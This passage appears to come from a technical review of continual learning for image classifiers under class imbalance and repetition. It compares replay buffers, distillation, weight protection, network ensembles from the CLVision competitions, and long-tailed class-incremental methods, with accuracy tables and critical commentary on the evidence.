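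The full method forgot more than that competitor on the imbalanced stream, with an average drop from peak accuracy of 8.2 points against 2.2, but still ended with higher accuracy. When the network had to distinguish all classes without knowing the group, which method scored higher depended on buffer size. On CIFAR-10 with 200 places, a selector that matches gradients reached 42.3% and CARES 40.3%. With 2,000 places, CARES reached 54.9% and the selector 52.3%. Neither difference is large, given that accuracy varied by several points between runs.

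### Replaying only a middle band

Training time may be a tighter constraint than memory. In 2022, Lesort and colleagues stored 200 pictures for every class but limited how many classes they replayed. Their frequency replay skips classes with an occurrence frequency above 0.1, on the assumption that the stream repeats them often enough, and classes below 0.01, to limit the amount of replay. It replays a class between these thresholds if the class has already appeared a few times and is absent from the current experience.

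On the o-th appearance of a class, the learner replaces 200/o of the stored pictures with new ones, and never fewer than ten. A class therefore brings new pictures into the buffer each time it returns, even late in the stream.

Lesort and colleagues tested frequency replay on a hundred Tiny ImageNet classes with very unequal frequencies. Each experience contained ten classes and applied a different distortion to the images. Over 2,500 experiences, frequency replay added 5,320 class appearances to the 25,000 that plain training processes, an increase of 21%. Replaying every absent class would have added 193,445, bringing the total to about 8.7 times that of plain training.

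Frequency replay was more accurate than plain training and than the same amount of replay with random classes. Over ten runs, the advantage over random replay had a p-value of 0.04, which is fairly weak evidence. Lesort and colleagues did not run full replay, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by replaying less.

Accuracy also rose on classes with expected frequencies below 0.01. Lesort and colleagues attribute this to early luck, which can put a rare class's estimated frequency in the middle band. Since replays also raise the estimate, such a class is likely to stay there. Replay pauses when the estimate exceeds 0.1 and resumes when it falls below, so the network trains on the class in about one experience out of ten. Two equally rare classes can therefore be replayed at very different rates.

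### Whether very rare classes deserve replay

Frequency replay leaves out the rarest classes by design, whereas a frequency-aware buffer gives them the largest shares. The case for leaving them out is weaker than it seems, because replaying a class in every tenth experience takes the same computation whether the class returns once in fifty experiences or once in a thousand, and storing a class with few pictures takes little memory. In the earlier SCoLe experiments, networks retained almost nothing of classes with frequencies below 0.01, so accuracy on these classes has the most room to improve.

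The main difficulty is that the learner may have only a few pictures of such a class. If weighted replay drew ten pictures per step for 1,000 steps, the robot would replay each of 100 stored pictures of fire extinguishers about 33 times. If a reservoir buffer had kept only nine, the robot would replay each about 370 times. The network could memorise those nine pictures and still fail to recognise a fire extinguisher in another corner of the building.

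In 2024, Liu and colleagues warned that rebalancing easily makes networks overfit tail classes, fitting the training pictures at the expense of new ones. The buffer experiments don't measure this directly. In the COCOseq results, the benefit of repeating tail pictures clearly outweighed any overfitting, but a minority class there could have up to 200 pictures. The smallest classes in the CIFAR-100 streams of Chrysakis and Moens had five, and we can't tell from the published averages how those classes did. A useful test would compare accuracy on the stored pictures with accuracy on new pictures of the same class, for classes with 5, 50 and 500 examples.

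Equal shares do not guarantee equal retention either, as Tamajo and colleagues found.

### Imbalance without stored pictures

Privacy rules or lack of space can prevent a learner from storing old pictures. In prototype rehearsal, the learner instead keeps a summary of each old class, usually the average feature vector and the spread around it. It then draws artificial feature vectors from a bell-shaped distribution around the average and trains on them alongside new pictures.

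Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, point out that splitting each training step evenly between new and old classes creates an imbalance even if the original stream was perfectly balanced. They used 64 real pictures from new classes and 64 artificial vectors for old classes per step. When Tiny ImageNet arrives in twenty experiences of ten classes, the last experience has 190 old classes. Each step then contains an average of 6.4 examples per new class and 0.34 per old class, a ratio of 19 to 1.

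Their theorem applies to a fixed feature extractor, a constant number of new classes per experience and far fewer rehearsal examples than real ones for each class. As the number of experiences grows without limit, the average probability that the network assigns to the correct old class tends to zero. This alone doesn't show that the network misclassifies old classes, because the number of classes also grows without limit, and with a thousand classes a probability of 1% can still be the highest. The ratio of real to rehearsal examples per class is better evidence that the network favours new classes.

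Drawing more artificial vectors did not improve accuracy. Raising the number per step from 64 to 256 cut the ratio in the last of the twenty experiences from 19 to about 5, but final accuracy went from 28.4% to 27.2%, a change within the variation between runs. More samples from the same summary add no information about the class, and the summary becomes outdated as the feature extractor changes.

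What helped was placing the artificial examples differently. Xu and Krawczyk take a vector p for an old class, find the nearest feature vector e from another class, and mix them:

x = λp + (1 − λ)e

They keep λ above one half, so that x is closer to p, and label x with the old class. These mixtures lie nearer the boundary, where the network makes its mistakes. With 64 of them added to each step, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 30.4%.

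Xu and Krawczyk also weight the loss by the age of each class, which raised accuracy to 30.9% on its own and to 31.8% combined with the mixing. As printed, the formula gives a class its greatest weight when it is new, then lowers it to as little as about a fifth of that. They argue that the network would otherwise pay too much attention to a few narrow summaries. But this moves weight away from the oldest classes, and a correction for the 19-to-1 ratio would do the opposite, so it is hard to attribute the gain to a better balance between old and new classes.

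## Distillation, weight protection and separate sub-networks when classes return

A learner that cannot store pictures can keep a copy of its earlier network. Distillation uses the copy's outputs as training targets, and weight protection keeps the new weights close to the copy's. An ensemble keeps using the old networks alongside new ones. Researchers developed many of these methods for streams in which classes never return, and repetition changes which methods work best.

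### Imitating the previous network

*Learning without Forgetting* (2016) introduced LwF, a widely used distillation method. Before each experience, the learner saves a copy of the network. It then trains the network on the new pictures with two losses. One is the usual cross-entropy loss on the labels, and the other grows when the network's probabilities for a picture differ from the copy's. The learner needs no old pictures, because it runs the copy on the new ones.

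In the earlier example, a network looked at a cup and gave probabilities of 0.67 for cup, 0.24 for plate and 0.09 for fire extinguisher. Training on the label alone would push the last of these toward zero. Suppose the distillation loss has weight λ and the copy gave class i a probability of qᵢ. The gradient for the class's logit is then

(pᵢ − yᵢ) + λ(pᵢ − qᵢ)

which is zero when pᵢ = (yᵢ + λqᵢ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the probability of a fire extinguisher settles at 0.045. But in the next experience the learner copies this newer network, so the target drops to 0.045 and the probability to 0.023. After ten experiences without fire extinguishers, about a thousandth of the original probability is left. When the class returns, its labelled pictures raise its outputs again, and the next copy helps to preserve them. This calculation follows a single picture and ignores changes to the features,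 but it suggests that distillation slows forgetting without stopping it, and so benefits from regular returns.

*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) warns that the new pictures can also be a poor sample of earlier tasks, so distillation helps mainly when old and new tasks look alike. Pictures of red vases might preserve much more about fire extinguishers than pictures of plates would.

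### Anchoring important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) Σₖ Fₖ (wₖ − wₖ*)²

Here wₖ* is the value of weight k after earlier training, Fₖ estimates how much that weight matters for the earlier data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 from its earlier value adds 0.5 to the loss if Fₖ is 100 and 0.005 if Fₖ is 1. The network therefore learns new classes mostly by changing weights that mattered little for the earlier data.

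When an old class returns with new pictures, the weights that need to change may be the protected ones. A strong penalty on changing them could then preserve a poor early representation of the class.

### From no repetition to full repetition

In 2023, Hemati and colleagues compared these methods with replay on their slot-based streams, which use every picture once and let all classes return equally often. As repetition increased, replay's advantage shrank. LwF was consistently more accurate than plain training on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy quickly matched and then exceeded that of replay.

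EWC did much less well. Hemati and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The choice made no difference on MNIST, but on the two harder datasets large values cut accuracy sharply, to the level of plain training. The weakest penalty, 0.1, worked best. They conclude that natural repetition already keeps the network fairly stable and that only LwF adds much to this.

Weight protection looks better in later experiments with masking. In *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2025), the first experience covered half of the CIFAR-100 classes, using half of their pictures. Every class then had a 15% chance of appearing in each of the next 99 experiences. The table shows average class accuracy on the classes seen so far. MAS is another weight-protection method, and Horde is an ensemble.

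| Method | Equal frequencies, experience 10 | Experience 40 | Experience 99 | Unequal frequencies, experience 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 25.8% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 39.3% |
| LwF | 44.5% | 44.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| EWC | 37.4% | 46.7% | 54.4% | 49.9% |
| MAS | 38.2% | 48.6% | 55.6% | 51.9% |
| Horde | 50.4% | 53.4% | 55.1% | 54.6% |

LwF started well ahead of EWC but hardly improved, as one might expect of a network repeatedly trained to match its predecessor. EWC and MAS gained about 17 points between experiences 10 and 99. In a longer stream, with 149 experiences after the first, they reached 57.2% and 59.0%, while Horde stayed near 54%.

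Weight protection worked this well only when the learner also froze the output weights of absent classes. Otherwise the newest classes dominated the output layer, and accuracy collapsed however well the penalty protected the rest of the network. The networks in the slot-based sweep were trained without this freezing, which may be why EWC failed there, although the experiments also differed in other ways, including stream length.

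Some methods that do well without repetition did badly in these streams. For example, PASS, which combines distillation with stored class averages, averaged 62.1% accuracy over a class-incremental stream and 30.2% over one with repetition. Tscheschner and colleagues suspect that averages based on part of a class's pictures distort the features, and that distillation then passes the distortion on. But the repeating stream also had half as many pictures in its first experience and about 130 pictures per class in each later one, instead of 500, so repetition itself may not have caused the drop.

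### Varying only the frequencies

The last column of the table comes from a fairly direct test of unequal frequency. Tscheschner and colleagues kept the average repetition probability at about 0.15 but drew a separate value for each class from a beta distribution, which puts about nine in ten classes between 0.05 and 0.28.

They call the effect minor because accuracy averaged over the whole stream fell by at most about two points for nearly all methods. Final accuracy fell further, by 4.5 points for EWC and 4.6 for LwF. The exact size of these losses is uncertain, because there were five runs with standard deviations of roughly two to three points. If EWC's entire loss came from the least frequent quarter of the classes, those classes would have lost 18 points on average, but there are no per-class accuracies to check this. The class frequencies were also much less unequal than in streams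 that mix frequencies of 1.0 and 0.1.

Horde lost only half a point. It trains separate feature extractors on selected experiences and then freezes them, so later training cannot overwrite them, however long a class is absent. A single output layer takes the features from all extractors as input. To train this layer on absent classes, Horde shifts and rescales the features of current pictures to match the average and standard deviation of an absent class. For example, a feature value of 5 in a class with average 4 and standard deviation 2 becomes 10.5 in a class with average 10 and standard deviation 1.

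If a class has not appeared since Horde added an extractor, the learner has to estimate the class's average in that extractor's features. Once the class returns, the learner can calculate the average from its new examples.

### The 2023 competition

An early version of Horde came third in the 2023 CLVision workshop competition on streams with repetition. Participants could not store images but could keep up to 200 other items, such as feature vectors. They had to use ResNet-18, a small standard network, but could make several copies of it. Training had to fit into 4,000 MB of memory on one graphics processor and finish within 500 minutes. The rules set no limit on computation at test time.

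The five best teams from the first round could revise their methods before the final, which used three new streams. The winning method was HAT-CIR.

1. For each new experience, the learner creates two networks with different random starting weights.
2. It trains them with a contrastive loss, which pulls the feature vectors of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.
3. It adds an output layer and continues training with cross-entropy.
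4. It stores both networks and never changes them again.
5. For a test picture, it scores each class by averaging the class's logits from the last three experiences that contained it, with weights of 1, 2 and 3. The class with the highest score wins.

Suppose the networks trained in the last three experiences with umbrellas give umbrella logits of 2, 5 and 4, from oldest to newest, and their weights are 1, 2 and 3. The umbrella score is (1 × 2 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 4)/6 = 4. Networks that never trained on umbrellas don't affect it.

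The "HAT" in the name stands for hard attention to the task, a technique that uses learned masks to divide one network between experiences. The team used it in the first round and dropped it for the final.

DWGRNet, another finalist, also trains a separate network for each experience. The next table gives the final accuracies that Hemati and colleagues reported in 2024. The last column is for a class-incremental stream with twenty experiences of five classes each.

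| | Stream 4 | Stream 5 | Stream 6 | Average | No repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Repetition probability, most to least frequent class* | 1 to 0.025 | 1 to 0.063 | 0.05 for all | | |
| *Mean repetition probability* | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | | |
| HAT-CIR | 63.6% | 68.0% | 56.6% | 62.8% | 24.3% |
| Horde | 40.8% | 45.8% | 36.7% | 41.1% | 3.4% |
| DWGRNet | 42.1% | 44.4% | 36.2% | 40.9% | 7.6% |
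| Replay, 2,000 pictures | 18.6% | 27.6% | 19.6% | 21.9% | 25.4% |
| LwF | 10.2% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 9.8% | 1.8% |
| EWC | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Plain training | 9.1% | 11.5% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 1.7% |

With repetition, HAT-CIR scored 62.75%, against 21.91% for replay with 2,000 pictures. Without repetition, replay scored slightly higher than HAT-CIR, at 25.35% against 24.30%. In both cases, one network trained on all the data at once scored 65.12%. HAT-CIR came close to that score with repetition, but it used a hundred networks, and an ensemble of jointly trained networks would probably have scored higher than a single one.

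LwF barely outperformed plain training here, although it did well in the slot-based sweep. These streams had much less repetition than the upper end of that sweep, and the organisers ran LwF with its default settings.

### Unequal frequency in the competition

Two of the final streams had unequal repetition probabilities and one had equal ones. The winner did worst on the equal stream, but that stream also had the least repetition on average, and the three streams differed in how early their classes first appeared. The result is therefore not evidence that inequality helps. Hemati and colleagues published no accuracies for individual classes, so the competition mostly shows the effect of repetition and provides little evidence about the effect of unequal frequency.

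The averages set a lower bound on HAT-CIR's average accuracy on infrequent classes. In stream 4, the formula for the repetition probabilities gives 83 of the hundred classes a probability below 0.1. Even if the network recognised every picture of the other 17, its accuracy on these 83 must have averaged at least 56% for the overall figure to reach 63.6%. Its accuracy on the rarest ten could still have been much lower.

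The design should help infrequent classes, because later training cannot erase their networks. Frequent classes also gain little from their extra appearances, since only the last three count. But a class that has appeared once depends on the networks from a single experience.

### Why varied company might help

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A network trained on cups and umbrellas therefore learns the difference between their logits, but the loss does not fix their overall level. If another network is trained only on plates and fire extinguishers, a logit of 4 for an umbrella in the first and 5 for a fire extinguisher in the second may give no indication of which is more likely.

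This problem can be serious, as in DWGRNet's first-round results. Averaging the outputs of its networks gave an accuracy of 18.3%. Dividing each network's logits by the entropy of its prediction, which gives confident networks more influence, raised accuracy to 41.6%.

When a class returns, it usually appears alongside different classes. One network might be trained to distinguish umbrellas from cups, and a later one to distinguish umbrellas from fire extinguishers. Hemati and colleagues speculate that this variety produces richer features. They also compare it to bagging, which trains many models on different random samples of the data and combines their predictions.

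Averaging could also make different networks' outputs more comparable. If each experience shifted the logits by a random and independent amount, HAT-CIR's weighted average over three experiences would reduce the typical shift to about 62% of its original size. A class that has appeared only once would keep the full shift, so its score could easily be too high or too low.

The explanation is plausible but untested. An experiment could test it by keeping every class's frequency the same and varying only how many other classes each one appears with. Lesort and colleagues found that the share of allowed pairs mattered for a single network, but nobody in the competition tried this experiment with an ensemble.

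Even perfect retention does not fully replace training on all the data together. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) divided datasets randomly into four parts and saved a copy of the network after training on each. They then trained a new output layer on the combined features of all the copies, using all the data. This ensemble had forgotten nothing, but it was still less accurate than a network trained on all the parts together.

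LwF came close to the ensemble but not to joint training. Replay matched the ensemble when the buffer held about 15% of the earlier pictures, and with 30% it closed half of the remaining gap to joint training. Hess and colleagues conclude that replay prevents forgetting and also lets the network find features useful across old and new data. The parts of their dataset were random samples, so the experiment measures the value of seeing pictures together, not the value of varied class pairings in particular.

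### The cost of keeping every network

HAT-CIR kept two networks for each of the fifty experiences. Using fewer networks, or sharing them between experiences, was much less accurate.

| Arrangement | Networks in total | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all experiences, divided by masks | 1 | 38.9% |
| Five groups of experiences, two networks each | 10 | 45.9% |
| Ten groups of experiences, ten networks each | 100 | 51.2% |
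| Fifty single experiences, two networks each | 100 | 62.8% |

Adding separate networks for new experiences did not lengthen training, since the learner trains only the current pair, but test time and storage grow with the stream. A slim ResNet-18 has about 1.1 million weights, according to Tscheschner and colleagues, so a hundred such networks take up about 440 MB. All 50,000 CIFAR-100 training pictures take up about 150 MB uncompressed, so on this dataset the method saves no space compared with storing them all. It would still be useful where privacy rules forbid keeping pictures.

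The learner could discard a network once each of its classes had appeared in three later experiences. It would keep networks with infrequent classes longest, so a few such classes could account for much of the storage.

Horde limits its size in advance. The 2025 version has at most ten feature extractors and about 21 million weights, slightly fewer than in the two full-sized networks that distillation needs during training.

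### Adding unlabelled pictures

The 2024 competition had a hundred classes to learn over fifty experiences, each with 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled pictures. In one scenario, the unlabelled pictures showed the same classes as the labelled ones. In another, they could show any of the hundred classes, and in a third, they also included thirty irrelevant classes.

A method with separate sub-networks won again in the 2024 CLVISION challenge. In *The Championship-Winning Solution for the 5th CLVISION Challenge 2024*, Pan, Li and Yang (2024) gave each experience its own part of a single network and averaged each class's logits over the parts that had trained on that class. They also used the unlabelled pictures to improve the features, and reached 48.05% in the final.

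Distillation did better here than in 2023. In *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation and Dynamic Self-Supervised Learning for Continual Learning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the network imitate several earlier versions of itself on the unlabelled pictures, which raised accuracy from 19.54% to 39.82%. They also trained the network to recognise how far a picture was rotated, which raised accuracy to 42.00%, enough for second place.

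The team in fourth place applied LwF to both labelled and unlabelled pictures. In *Technical Report for the 5th CLVision Challenge at CVPR*, Moraiti and Karypidis (2025) report that accuracy rose over the organisers' baseline by 9.5 points when the unlabelled pictures showed only current classes, by 11.8 points when they could show any class to be learned, and by 14.1 points when they also included irrelevant classes. They attribute the larger gains to unlabelled pictures of classes the network had met before, which help it remember those classes.

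This could help with infrequent classes, because an unlabelled picture of a fire extinguisher is much better for preserving the old network's knowledge of fire extinguishers than a picture of a plate. But none of the three teams reported accuracy by class frequency. If the unlabelled pictures come from the robot's own camera, fire extinguishers will be rare among them too, so the extra pictures would have to come from elsewhere, such as the internet.

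## Long-tailed streams in which classes never return

In a long-tailed class-incremental stream, each class arrives in a single experience, so classes differ in size but not in how often they return. The network can do poorly on a class because it saw too few images of it or because it trained on other classes afterwards. The order of the classes determines how these two problems combine.

### A three-step example

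In this invented stream, the robot sees 500 pictures of cups and 5 of fire extinguishers in the first experience, 500 of plates in the second and 5 of umbrellas in the third. Suppose training brings a class with 500 pictures to 90% accuracy and a class with 5 pictures to 30%, and each later experience removes 40% of the remaining accuracy. The last two columns each change one of these assumptions.

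| | After experience 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 3, if each experience removes only 10% | After 3, if 5 pictures are enough for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | 90% | 54% | 32% | 73% | 32% |
| Fire extinguishers | 30% | 18% | 11% | 24% | 22% |
| Umbrellas | | | 30% | 30% | 60% |

Forgetting is the only thing that lowers the network's accuracy on cups, so better retention more than doubles their final accuracy. The network has had no time to forget umbrellas, so it can improve on them only by learning better from five pictures. It both learns fire extinguishers poorly and forgets them, and solving only one of these problems still leaves their accuracy below 25%.

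Replay also changes the class sizes. If the learner stores up to 20 pictures per class, it keeps only 20 of the 500 cup pictures after the first experience, but all five fire extinguisher pictures. The ratio between the two classes falls from 100 to 4, but the 500 new pictures of plates outnumber both.

Older classes can also outnumber new ones in training. In the ordered version of long-tailed CIFAR-100 described earlier, the last ten classes have about 60 pictures in total, while a buffer with up to twenty pictures of each of the ninety older classes holds about 1,660. This imbalance works against the network's usual bias toward recent classes.

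Arrival order affects recognition even among old classes with equal numbers of stored pictures. In *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, Ma and Zhu (2026) found that the network recognised fewer pictures of classes that had arrived earlier, but was more often correct when it predicted those classes. They attribute this to the greater number of training steps that had pushed down the earlier classes' logits.

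Their remedy changes the loss for a picture of class y to

L = −log [exp(o_y) / (exp(o_y) + α Σ wₖ exp(oₖ))], summed over all k other than y

The weight wₖ is between 0 and 1 and falls while class k is absent, approaching zero if the absence is long enough, which amounts to masking the class. The constant α makes the loss equal to ordinary cross-entropy when balanced classes arrive evenly mixed. Logit adjustment also scales the exponentials by recent class frequency, but this loss keeps the correct class at full weight.

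With 2,000 stored CIFAR-100 images, this loss raised the final accuracy of ordinary replay from 42.4% to 47.6% at the best setting. Accuracy rose for most old classes but fell for some of the most recent ones.

### Existing methods on ordered and shuffled streams

In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested existing methods on CIFAR-100 and 100 ImageNet classes, mostly with an imbalance factor of 100 and five or ten experiences after the large first one.

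Much of the loss in accuracy came from the data rather than from learning the classes in sequence. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a network trained on all classes at once fell from 68.6% to 36.9% when the classes became long-tailed. The long-tailed version also has less than a quarter as many images, so some of this drop would probably have occurred with a balanced dataset of that size.

The next table covers CIFAR-100 with five later experiences. EEIL, LUCIR and PODNET all combine replay with distillation. The figures are average incremental accuracy, the mean of the accuracies measured after each experience on the classes seen so far. The second figure in each cell is for the same method with the two-stage training that Liu and colleagues proposed.

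| | Balanced | Ordered, largest first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEIL | 57.4 / 59.1% | 38.5 / 39.0% | 31.9 / 34.2% |
| LUCIR | 61.2 / 63.5% | 42.7 / 45.9% | 35.1 / 39.4% |
| PODNET | 63.2 / 64.6% | 44.1 / 44.4% | 34.6 / 36.4% |

The three methods lost between 18 and 29 points when the classes became long-tailed. The ordered stream looks easier than the shuffled one at least partly because the results are averages, and its first score covers only the fifty largest classes. This is how PODNET can average 44.1% when joint training on all the data ends at 36.9%.

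The two-stage method works as follows in each experience.

1. The learner draws pictures at random from the new data and the buffer, so large classes dominate, and trains the whole network with the usual protection against forgetting.
2. It then draws every class equally often. It freezes the output weights of earlier classes and trains those of the new classes, together with one scaling factor per class that multiplies the class's logit.
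3. It discards the scaling factors before the next experience.

The idea, taken from long-tailed learning on fixed datasets, is that unbalanced sampling is good for learning features and balanced sampling for training the output layer. Gains were larger in shuffled streams, reaching 6.4 points for EEIL on the ImageNet classes. The method also helped on balanced streams, probably because a small buffer makes old classes rarer than new ones.

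Balanced retraining can also do harm. With ten later experiences in a shuffled stream, LUCIR reached 34.6% without a second stage. Adding a second stage that neither froze the old output weights nor used scaling factors cut this to 23.4%. The second stage gave 37.4% with freezing alone, 38.1% with scaling alone, and 39.0% with both. Liu and colleagues explain that changes to the old output weights carry over into later experiences and damage the features.

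A method that adds a feature extractor for each experience reached only 29.5% on long-tailed streams. Separate networks did very well in the competitions with repetition, but an extractor has little to learn from when its experience contains only a few dozen pictures.

### Head classes first

Molahasani and colleagues based a training method on their theorem about imbalanced data. The method sorts the classes in a fixed dataset by size, divides them into groups and trains on the largest classes first. It then treats each group of smaller classes as a new experience and uses an existing continual-learning method to keep the network from forgetting the earlier groups.

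More groups mean less imbalance within each group but more chances to forget. For exponential class sizes, they choose the number of groups N that minimises

2B (F^(1/2N) − 1) / (F^(1/2N) + 1) + (N − 1)η

where F is the imbalance factor, B is an upper limit on the loss of any class, and η is the cost of forgetting at each transition. The table uses F = 100 and B = 1.

| Groups | Imbalance factor within each group | Cost of imbalance | Total if η = 0.4 | Total if η = 0.15 |
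|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.04 | 1.44 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 0.73 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.56 | 1.76 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 2.05 | 1.05 |

A method that forgets a lot should therefore use two groups, and one that forgets less can use four. Molahasani and colleagues used two for their weaker methods and four for their stronger ones.

On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 100, ordinary training reached 38.3% accuracy. Training in stages with SGP, which restricts the directions in which the weights can move, reached 50.7%. The best competing method, which limits the size of the weights, reached 53.4%. Of the 60 largest classes, 42 also improved over ordinary training, so the smaller classes did not gain simply at the expense of the larger ones.

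The training order was essential. Training on the tail first gave 36.0%, and a random order gave 32.3%. With few images in the first stage, the network presumably had poor features to preserve.

The average of the head and tail losses also has a theoretical upper bound. If the penalty for moving away from the head solution is strong enough, this average is at most the loss that the method minimises, plus half the head loss left after the first stage. Molahasani and colleagues checked the bound at 33 points for LwF and 33 for EWC, and it held at all of them. But the two methods reached only 45.1% and 44.4% accuracy, so satisfying the bound does not ensure high accuracy on new pictures.

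A learner cannot sort classes by size before they arrive, but the published class-incremental test uses ordered CIFAR-100, which already presents them from largest to smallest. Using the continual-learning method TPL, the approach reached 48.4% with five later experiences and 47.3% with ten. LUCIR with two-stage training reached 45.9% and 45.7%. Both methods received the classes in the same order, so order cannot explain the difference. The poor results for other orders suggest that the approach may do badly on shuffled streams, where rare classes can arrive first.

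### Missing directions in feature space

In July 2026, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions*, studied learners that calculate their output layer instead of training it step by step. A frozen, pre-trained network turns each picture into a feature vector. If the rows of Z are the feature vectors and the rows of Y are the labels, the output weights are

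W = (ZᵀZ + τI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

This is ridge regression, and τ sets how strongly it penalises large weights. ZᵀZ and ZᵀY are sums over pictures, so the learner can add each experience to the sums and then discard its pictures. The final weights are the same whatever order the experiences arrive in. An output layer trained this way forgets nothing, so its failures on tail classes must have another cause.

Tran and colleagues look for that cause in the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ, which measure how much the pictures vary along each direction in feature space. Five pictures of a fire extinguisher can span at most five directions in this 768-dimensional space. The eigenvalues are close to zero along directions that only tail classes use.

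Ridge regression with penalty τ multiplies the unpenalised solution along a direction with eigenvalue λ by λ/(λ + τ). For a head direction with λ = 100 and a tail direction with λ = 0.001, the factors are 99.99% and 9% when τ is 0.01, and 99% and 0.1% when τ is 1. A large penalty therefore nearly removes the tail direction, while a very small one leaves the solution sensitive to noise from the few tail images. The large penalty barely affects the head direction in this example, although Tran and colleagues say that a large penalty would suppress the head classes too.

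They argue that reweighting cannot solve the problem. Counting each of five pictures a hundred times enlarges the eigenvalues along the directions these pictures span and leaves all others at zero. Their method, Geometry-Spectral Rectification (GSR), instead mixes pairs of feature vectors from the same class:

z = (γz₁ + (1 − γ)z₂) / ‖γz₁ + (1 − γ)z₂‖

Dividing by the length matters because the midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 0.71. γ is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for small classes but is more often near 0 or 1 for large ones, so the mixtures for large classes stay closer to real pictures.

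But the mixture still lies in the plane that contains z₁ and z₂, so mixing alone, like reweighting, cannot add a missing direction. It could do so only if a nonlinear layer followed it.

The experiments also support reweighting more strongly than the argument does. Each stream split the classes over ten experiences, with 30% of the classes keeping all their pictures and the others having five each. GACL is a ridge-regression learner, AIR adds weights that are larger for rarer classes, and AnaCP first learns a projection that separates the classes. The frozen networks are DINOv2 and MoCo-v3.

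| Final accuracy | CIFAR-100, DINOv2 | CIFAR-100, MoCo-v3 | Tiny ImageNet, DINOv2 | Tiny ImageNet, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 48.8% | 30.8% | 43.0% | 30.0% |
| GACL with GSR | 65.5% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 58.0% |
| AIR | 64.9% | 65.1% | 69.2% | 63.8% |
| AnaCP | 72.9% | 57.4% | 73.0% | 62.0% |
| AnaCP with GSR | 82.5% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| Nearest class average | 80.4% | 55.3% | 78.2% | 58.7% |

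Across four datasets and two networks, AIR beat GACL with GSR in five of the eight comparisons, which suggests much of GACL's problem is an ordinary bias toward frequent classes. The nearest-average classifier, which ignores class sizes, supports this reading because it beat GACL by more than 30 points on both datasets with DINOv2. The frozen features therefore contained plenty of evidence about classes with five pictures.

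A different technique gives better support for the missing directions. It generates artificial tail features using the spread of head classes, which does add directions that the five pictures lack. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised GACL to 75.2%, compared with 68.8% for mixing in the same test. With AnaCP, mixing did better, reaching 78.8% compared with 75.8%.

GSR helped GACL more as the imbalance grew, with the gain rising from 4 points at an imbalance factor of 10 to almost 17 at a factor of 150. On CIFAR-100 at a factor of 100, accuracy on five of the smallest classes rose from 12.5% to 38.0%, while accuracy on five of the largest stayed at about 95%. If all thirty head classes averaged 95%, average accuracy on the seventy tail classes must have risen from about 29% to about 53%.

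### Experiences of unequal size

Zhang and He combined long-tailed food classes with experiences that contain very different numbers of classes. Their method, DIME, keeps a pre-trained network frozen. In each experience, it trains a small add-on module, called an adapter, using logit adjustment to offset unequal class sizes, and then merges the new adapter into the old one.

DIME sets the merging weights by the number of classes, so if five new classes join 95 old ones, the new adapter gets a weight of 5%. It also expresses both adapters in shared directions and makes only about a fifth of the planned change along the most important directions, so the new adapter's weight there is about 1%.

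The shared directions have no effect until the learner treats them differently. If M₁ = UΣV₁ᵀ and M₂ = UΣV₂ᵀ, averaging V₁ and V₂ gives the same result as averaging M₁ and M₂. Zhang and He report that this step alone raised accuracy from 66.7% to 67.2%, but the gain must have another cause, perhaps variation between runs. Weighting by class count brought accuracy to 68.0%, limiting changes along important directions brought it to 68.7%, and correcting for class frequency brought it to 69.3%.

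On four food datasets, DIME's final accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher than the strongest competitor's. The next table shows accuracy by experience size for one dataset, which reflects the diets of people with type 2 diabetes.

| | Experiences with many classes | Medium | Few classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 69.4% | 71.0% | 73.1% |
| TUNA | 68.6% | 65.7% | 37.8% |
| CL-LoRA | 49.9% | 57.9% | 76.4% |

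Accuracy is thus not always lowest on small experiences. TUNA largely loses them, while CL-LoRA does best on them and worst on large ones. DIME does well on small experiences even though their adapters get little weight, so the frozen network may supply much of the accuracy. The table groups classes by the experience they arrived in, and a small experience can contain popular foods, so the table provides no direct evidence about tail classes.

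### How much pre-training helps

*Compensating Visual Insufficiency with Stratified Language Guidance for Long-Tail Class Incremental Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP, a network pre-trained to match pictures with text. Without any training on the stream, CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cup". The table gives final accuracy after ten experiences. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other unusual depictions of 200 ImageNet classes.

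| Imbalance factor | CIFAR-100, 10 | CIFAR-100, 100 | ImageNet-R, 10 | ImageNet-R, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without pre-training | 52.4% | 39.0% | 57.0% | 52.1% |
| CLIP without further training | 62.1% | 62.1% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| CLIP with an adapter, no protection | 19.8% | 17.4% | 23.8% | 22.4% |
| The same with distillation | 64.7% | 60.9% | 69.5% | 65.8% |
| Full method | 72.0% | 64.0% | 76.1% | 72.1% |

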